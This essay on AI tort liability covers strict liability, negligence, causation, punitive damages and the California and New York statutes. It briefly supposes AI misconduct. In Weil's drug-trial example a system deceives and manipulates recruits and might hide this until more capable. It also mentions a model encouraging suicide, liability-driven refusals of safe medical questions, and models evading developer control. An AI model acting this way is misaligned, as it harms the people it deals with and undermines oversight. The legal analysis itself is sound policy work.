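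Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Developers are building powerful systems they do not fully understand, and following the best current practices may not make those systems safe. Developers also know more about the systems than any regulator or court. Weil argues that if they had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to use that knowledge, and to wait when the best available safeguards were not good enough.

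Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. The third Restatement says that the improper use of guns is dangerous, not their sale. If judges treated AI the same way, an estimate of residual risk would have to leave out most criminal misuse and count mainly the harm a model might do when its users were careful. Courts have not always excluded crimes, however. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), which Grady cites, the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after criminals blew up its store of explosives.

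Common usage is another obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call their development uncommon. A court could reply that millions of people use AI but only a few companies train the most advanced models. Whether the activity counts as common therefore depends largely on whether the court defines it as using AI or as training frontier models.

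### Who bears the risk that remains

Weil accepts that P in the Hand formula means the change in risk from a precaution. He objects that even a court that applied the formula perfectly would leave the remaining risk with the victims. The defendant gets the benefits of the activity but does not have to compensate the people it injures without negligence.

He shows how this can reward riskier choices. In his example, the chance of an injury after spending B dollars on care is 1/√(1 + B/100), so the first dollars reduce the risk much more than later ones. For each level of spending, the table gives the smallest loss at which the formula requires it and the expected harm that the victim still bears.

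| Required spending on care | Smallest loss that justifies it | Chance of injury left | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $341 | 70.7% | $241 |
| $300 | $1,293 | 50.0% | $646 |
| $500 | $2,566 | 40.8% | $1,048 |
| $1,000 | $6,795 | 30.2% | $2,049 |

Someone who chooses a more dangerous version of an activity has to spend more on care, but each additional $100 of care is accompanied by about $200 of additional harm to others. The defendant therefore bears less than a third of the added cost of the riskier choice. This result depends on how quickly precautions reduce the risk. If each $100 removed 1 percent of the remaining chance of injury, victims would be left with $10,000 of expected harm for any loss above $10,000.

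Court errors make the problem worse. Suppose a $900 precaution would prevent $1,000 of expected harm. A company that expects to escape liability in 15 percent of the cases it should lose would save only $850 in expected liability by taking the precaution, so it wouldn't spend the $900. A strictly liable company would, because no court has to decide whether it was careless.

The main economic reply, made by Landes and Posner, is that strict liability encourages too much risky activity by victims, such as planting crops beside a railroad that throws sparks. Weil partly agrees. He would keep the negligence rule for harm to people who chose to deal with the defendant. When the victim is a stranger and both sides were careful, he would divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the risk. Under this approach, a company that connected a fragile network to the internet might recover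 less from an AI developer than someone who caught an engineered virus, even if neither victim was careless.

Ramakrishnan is more concerned about benefits to other people. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but would collect only part of the good it did. The developer might therefore make its model refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine, because some users would misuse the answer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would deal with this by subsidizing the useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to make the model refuse that particular question.

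He also argues that strict liability gives poor incentives when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, the developer has $5 billion and a disaster would cost $200 billion. The last column below is the cost of each safety program plus $5 billion times the chance that the developer loses that money.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Developer's cost if strictly liable |
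|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic program. Under a negligence rule, if courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it to escape liability and avoid the $60 million expected cost of the basic program. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive program, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. A developer held to that standard would still choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's example therefore supports a negligence rule only if courts require less care than the Hand standard, or if extra precautions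 improve a developer's chances in court even when they fall short of it.

He proposes a compromise for egregious behavior, such as a model encouraging a user to kill himself. A jury could infer negligence from the behavior itself, so the plaintiff would not have to name a precaution or estimate ΔP. The developer could then answer with evidence that it took care.

### Causation depends on a ratio

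A plaintiff who proves breach must also prove causation. Under the usual "but-for" test, this means showing that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Grady describes breach and causation as different views of the same accident. A court judges breach by what the defendant could have known beforehand, and causation by what the evidence shows afterward.

Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster from 10 to 6 percent. Without it, 100 of every 1,000 deployments end in disaster, and with it, 60 do. If the precaution never causes a disaster, it would have prevented 40 of the original 100. Given that a disaster has happened, and with no other evidence, the chance that the precaution would have prevented it is therefore

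(P0 − P1) / P0 = r,

or 40 percent. To pass the but-for test on statistics alone, a precaution has to remove more than half the risk. The table applies both tests to a $1 million precaution against a $1 billion loss.

| P0 | P1 | Expected harm prevented | r | Breach? | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | $40 million | 40% | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | $80,000 | 80% | No | Yes |
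| 10% | 2% | $80 million | 80% | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the developer was clearly negligent but would not have to pay. In the second, the precaution would probably have prevented the disaster, but the disaster was so unlikely that the developer had no duty to spend $1 million on the precaution.

If a precaution can also cause harm, r is too low to use for causation. The filter on malicious code, for example, prevented 0.5 points of risk by obstructing criminals but added 0.2 by obstructing security researchers, so its net ΔP was 0.3 points. If the risk without the filter was 0.8 percent, r is 37.5 percent. But the filter would have prevented 62.5 percent of the attacks that happen without it (0.5 of the 0.8 points). An expert should use the net ΔP for breach and the 62.5 percent for causation.

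Evidence about the particular accident can matter more than these averages. In one of Grady's examples, a driver going 45 miles an hour through a school zone hits a child and leaves a 90-foot skid mark. The mark shows that he would have stopped in time at a lawful speed. If the child had jumped out from behind a bush directly in front of the car, driving at the speed limit would not have helped.

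An AI company's logs could serve the same purpose as the skid mark. The biological filter discussed earlier would have blocked half of the serious attackers, but half of those blocked would have found equally good help elsewhere, so it would have prevented only 25 percent of the attacks that depended on the developer's model. If the logs contain requests that the filter would certainly have blocked, the probability that it would have prevented the attack rises to 50 percent, which is still not "more likely than not". The plaintiff would also need some evidence that this attacker would not have found equally good help elsewhere.

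Passing the but-for test isn't always enough to establish legal causation. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a streetcar whose driver had been speeding. At a lower speed, the car would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But driving more slowly does not make a tree any less likely to hit a streetcar, so ΔP for such accidents was zero, and the court let the driver recover damages from the town. By the same reasoning, omitting a privacy test is not the legal cause of a cyberattack just because the test would have delayed the model's release until after the attack.

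### Paying for a share of the harm

Some scholars would replace the but-for test with proportional liability. If an omitted precaution had a 40 percent chance of preventing the injury, the plaintiff would recover 40 percent of the damages.

Under this approach, a negligent developer's expected payment would be P0 × r × L, which equals ΔP × L, the expected harm that the precaution would have prevented. In the first row of the table that is $40 million, whereas under the but-for test the developer would pay nothing if courts had only the statistics. In the third row, the developer's expected payment under that test would be $100 million for omitting a precaution that would have prevented $80 million of expected harm.

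If courts can tell which accidents the precaution would have prevented, however, the but-for test gives the same expected payment as proportional liability. In the first row, the developer would then pay in full for 40 percent of disasters and nothing for the rest. The but-for test also has the advantage of fully compensating the people whom the negligence hurt. The case for proportional liability is strongest when nobody can tell afterward which accidents the precaution would have prevented. That could easily be true after an AI catastrophe.

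In *Marginal Causation and Injurer Shirking*, Grady (2015) defends the traditional test but argues that courts already apply both it and the alternative in different situations, and that the two rules complement each other in reducing the cost of accidents. Many states, for example, let a patient recover part of the damages when a doctor's negligence reduced an already poor chance of survival.

In his 2013 work, Grady also gives a reason to limit the liability of negligent defendants. Making people pay for every consequence of slips like the surgical team's lost sponge could lead them to take worse precautions or give up useful activities. This concern is much weaker for reckless defendants, and courts sometimes relax the causation requirement for them. A weak r might therefore protect a developer that deliberately skipped a cheap and effective test less than one whose employee overlooked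 a warning.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Compensation can't deter a company from risking a disaster so large that nobody could collect the damages. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts should charge the company for it through punitive damages, which are added to the plaintiff's compensation. He imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a drug trial and manipulates them into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to complete a task, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. The developer would pay for the injuries and for the uninsurable risk it took.

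In the AXRP interview, he illustrates the method with a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. Those risks amount to 100 and about 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the total is $81 billion, which courts would divide among the smaller accidents they expected from such a system. If they expected ten, each award would include about $8.1 billion for deaths that never happened.

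This calculation uses the total uninsurable risk from one deployment, as the developer should have estimated it at the time. It does not require a ΔP, but it is very sensitive to the probability of extinction, its least certain input. Extinction accounts for nearly 99 percent of the $81 billion, so using an estimate ten times lower would reduce the award by almost 90 percent.

Weil's proposal also depends on changes in risk, because he wants larger awards when the steps that would prevent the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. Otherwise a developer could avoid punitive damages by fixing small, visible faults while leaving the larger danger in place. Preventing an AI from deceiving patients might reduce both risks, while correcting its table of drug doses probably would not.

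The proposal works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion. If there were 1,000 warning accidents for each catastrophe, courts could charge for a $10 trillion loss, or a million deaths, without any single award exceeding $10 billion. With only ten warning accidents per catastrophe, each award would have to be $1 trillion.

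Current law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. An $8.1 billion punitive award to a plaintiff with $10 million of injuries would be 810 times the compensation.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* doubts that liability does much to deter extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. It also notes that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, which is a serious problem for a formula that multiplies an award by that risk. It suggests that a collective insurance scheme, like the one for nuclear power, might eventually work better.

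### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk by its total size. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

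- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or other such conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The statute gives no percentage for a "material" risk. A headline estimate can't supply one, because the definition concerns one developer's models. ΔP can't supply one either, because a risk can be material even if no available precaution would reduce it.

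The definition does make one comparison with a world without the model, by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore exclude a risk by showing that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides them. This prevents successive companies from each treating the previous company's model as part of the background risk.

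New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of the same four types or through autonomous conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law. That version also prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so permission to release a model would have depended on the risk remaining after safeguards. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to California's law. Those amendments may have changed the definition or removed the prohibition, so anyone applying the Act would need to check both.

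According to Ramakrishnan, both statutes require developers to disclose their precautions against such harms. A plaintiff could use those disclosures as evidence of what a developer foresaw and which safeguards it had. But only California's attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, so an injured person still needs a tort claim. The thresholds do not limit that claim, so a developer whose models pose no material risk of a 50-person disaster can still be negligent for omitting a cheap safeguard that would have protected one user.
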